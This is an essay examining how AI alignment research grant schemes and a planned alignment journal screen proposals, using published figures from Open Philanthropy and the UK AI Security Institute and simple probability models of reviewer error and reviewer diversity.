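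Open Philanthropy asked for 300-word expressions of interest for its $40 million research call in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and describes the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for three of them: more transparent AI architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It explained that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones in these areas.

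This unusual candor lets applicants choose a topic that the evaluators understand. But a high bar works badly when evaluators cannot judge quality. Suppose they pass a tenth of proposals, and their scores correlate at 0.7 with the proposals' true worth. Under the normal model, a proposal in the top 5% has about a 58% chance of passing. If the correlation is 0.3, that chance falls to about 25%.

As a partial remedy, Open Philanthropy also expected to consider planning grants of three to six months for moonshots. These would pay applicants to develop their ideas and discuss them with advisers before proposing a full project, which would give evaluators more to judge than 300 words. However, moonshot applicants also needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, so a newcomer with a radical idea would probably not qualify.

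The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, the largest scheme in this field with published figures for each stage. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available. At least 87% of applications were rejected at the first stage, and 59% of those shortlisted won funding.

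Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project started with a form that included a problem statement of up to 500 words. The institute's Research Sponsors, who give applicants expert advice, read these forms. Expert reviewers and a separate board then judged the full proposals. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* schedules the first-stage results one week after the deadline. Reading 800 applications at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, though staff could have started before the deadline.

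According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, an application had to pass all five first-stage criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. A very original proposal could therefore fail because its method looked unproven. If a proposal has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, and the judgements are independent, it has only a 33% chance of meeting all five. The Institute also told applicants that it would assess them holistically, so the rule may have been less strict in practice.

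*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute's team deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The winners include economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Choosing topics this way helps work that the community neglects but the institute values, and does less for ideas that both overlook.

The UK AI Security Institute gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, but told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in later rounds. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. If a scheme does not run again, a proposal that was unlucky in its first reviewers cannot be resubmitted there to different ones.

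The UK AI Security Institute used more than 150 external reviewers for the first stage of another grant programme. That screen was less strict, and more of the selection happened in later stages.

| Scheme | First readers | Passed the first stage | Final awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Awards | Four first-round judges | Not published | 7 main prizes from 118 entries |
| Alignment Project | The institute's Research Sponsors | 101 of more than 800 (under 13%) | 60 |
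| The institute's other programme | More than 150 external reviewers | 82 of more than 300 (about 27%) | 20 |

As far as their published procedures show, neither government programme used mainly students to screen proposals. Neither has reported sending a random sample of rejected proposals to full review.

### Letting reviewers volunteer

The founders of *Alignment*, a planned journal for the field, want to draw reviewers from a wider community. Under their 2026 plan, the journal would publicly announce each paper under review, and any researcher could volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Editors would check the volunteers' expertise, normally invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author, and look for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines. The founders expect to pay most reviewers $500 to $2,000 per paper.

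An open call could attract a reviewer who understands an unusual paper's method, even one the editors have never heard of. It may also attract people biased for or against the paper, so editors would still make the final choice. One of the reviewers of each accepted paper would also write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, so readers would learn more than that it was accepted.

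But the journal would announce a paper only after it survived desk rejection, and the founders have not yet decided how desk rejection will work. If a junior editor rejected an unfamiliar paper then, no volunteer would ever hear of it. The journal could avoid this by announcing short summaries of all submissions before the first decision, although some authors might not want to publicise a paper that the journal then rejects.

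### Are juniors more open-minded?

Junior reviewers may be less attached to established research agendas. A senior researcher who has spent ten years on one approach has a reputation, and perhaps an organisation, that depends on its success, while a student loses little by changing direction. That freedom could be valuable in a field whose main approaches may turn out to be wrong.

But students may also have learned the field recently from a single reading list. The Awards announcement directed newcomers to one page of resources and expressed the hope that the contest would help them "think like an alignment researcher". This advice was for entrants, but students who screen proposals may have had a similar introduction. If they were taught that alignment is a fixed set of problems, they may treat proposals about anything else as misunderstandings. A senior researcher is more likely to remember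 when those problems were new, or to have watched an earlier agenda fail.

Ambition could have the same effect, because students who hope to work for the senior judges have a reason to pass proposals they think those judges will like. The screen would then agree more often with the final panel, which would lower its measured miss rate, but it would be worse at finding ideas the panel had not considered.

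No published study compares junior and senior reviewers of AI safety proposals. The comparisons at large conferences are a poor substitute, because computer science has more settled standards than alignment theory. The argument about shared training is plausible, but it is therefore untested. Organisers could test it by recording which courses and mentors each reviewer had, then checking whether reviewers with the same background reject the same proposals.

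While standards are unsettled, a mixed group of reviewers is safer than a uniform one, provided that the decision rule gives weight to minority support. Suppose three students from one course each have a 10% chance of liking a good but unfamiliar proposal. Even if they judge independently, it passes only 27% of the time under a champion rule, where one supporter is enough. Replacing one student with a reader from another field, such as economics, who has a 70% chance of liking it raises that to 76%. If the proposal needs a majority, the mixed group passes it only 14% of the time.
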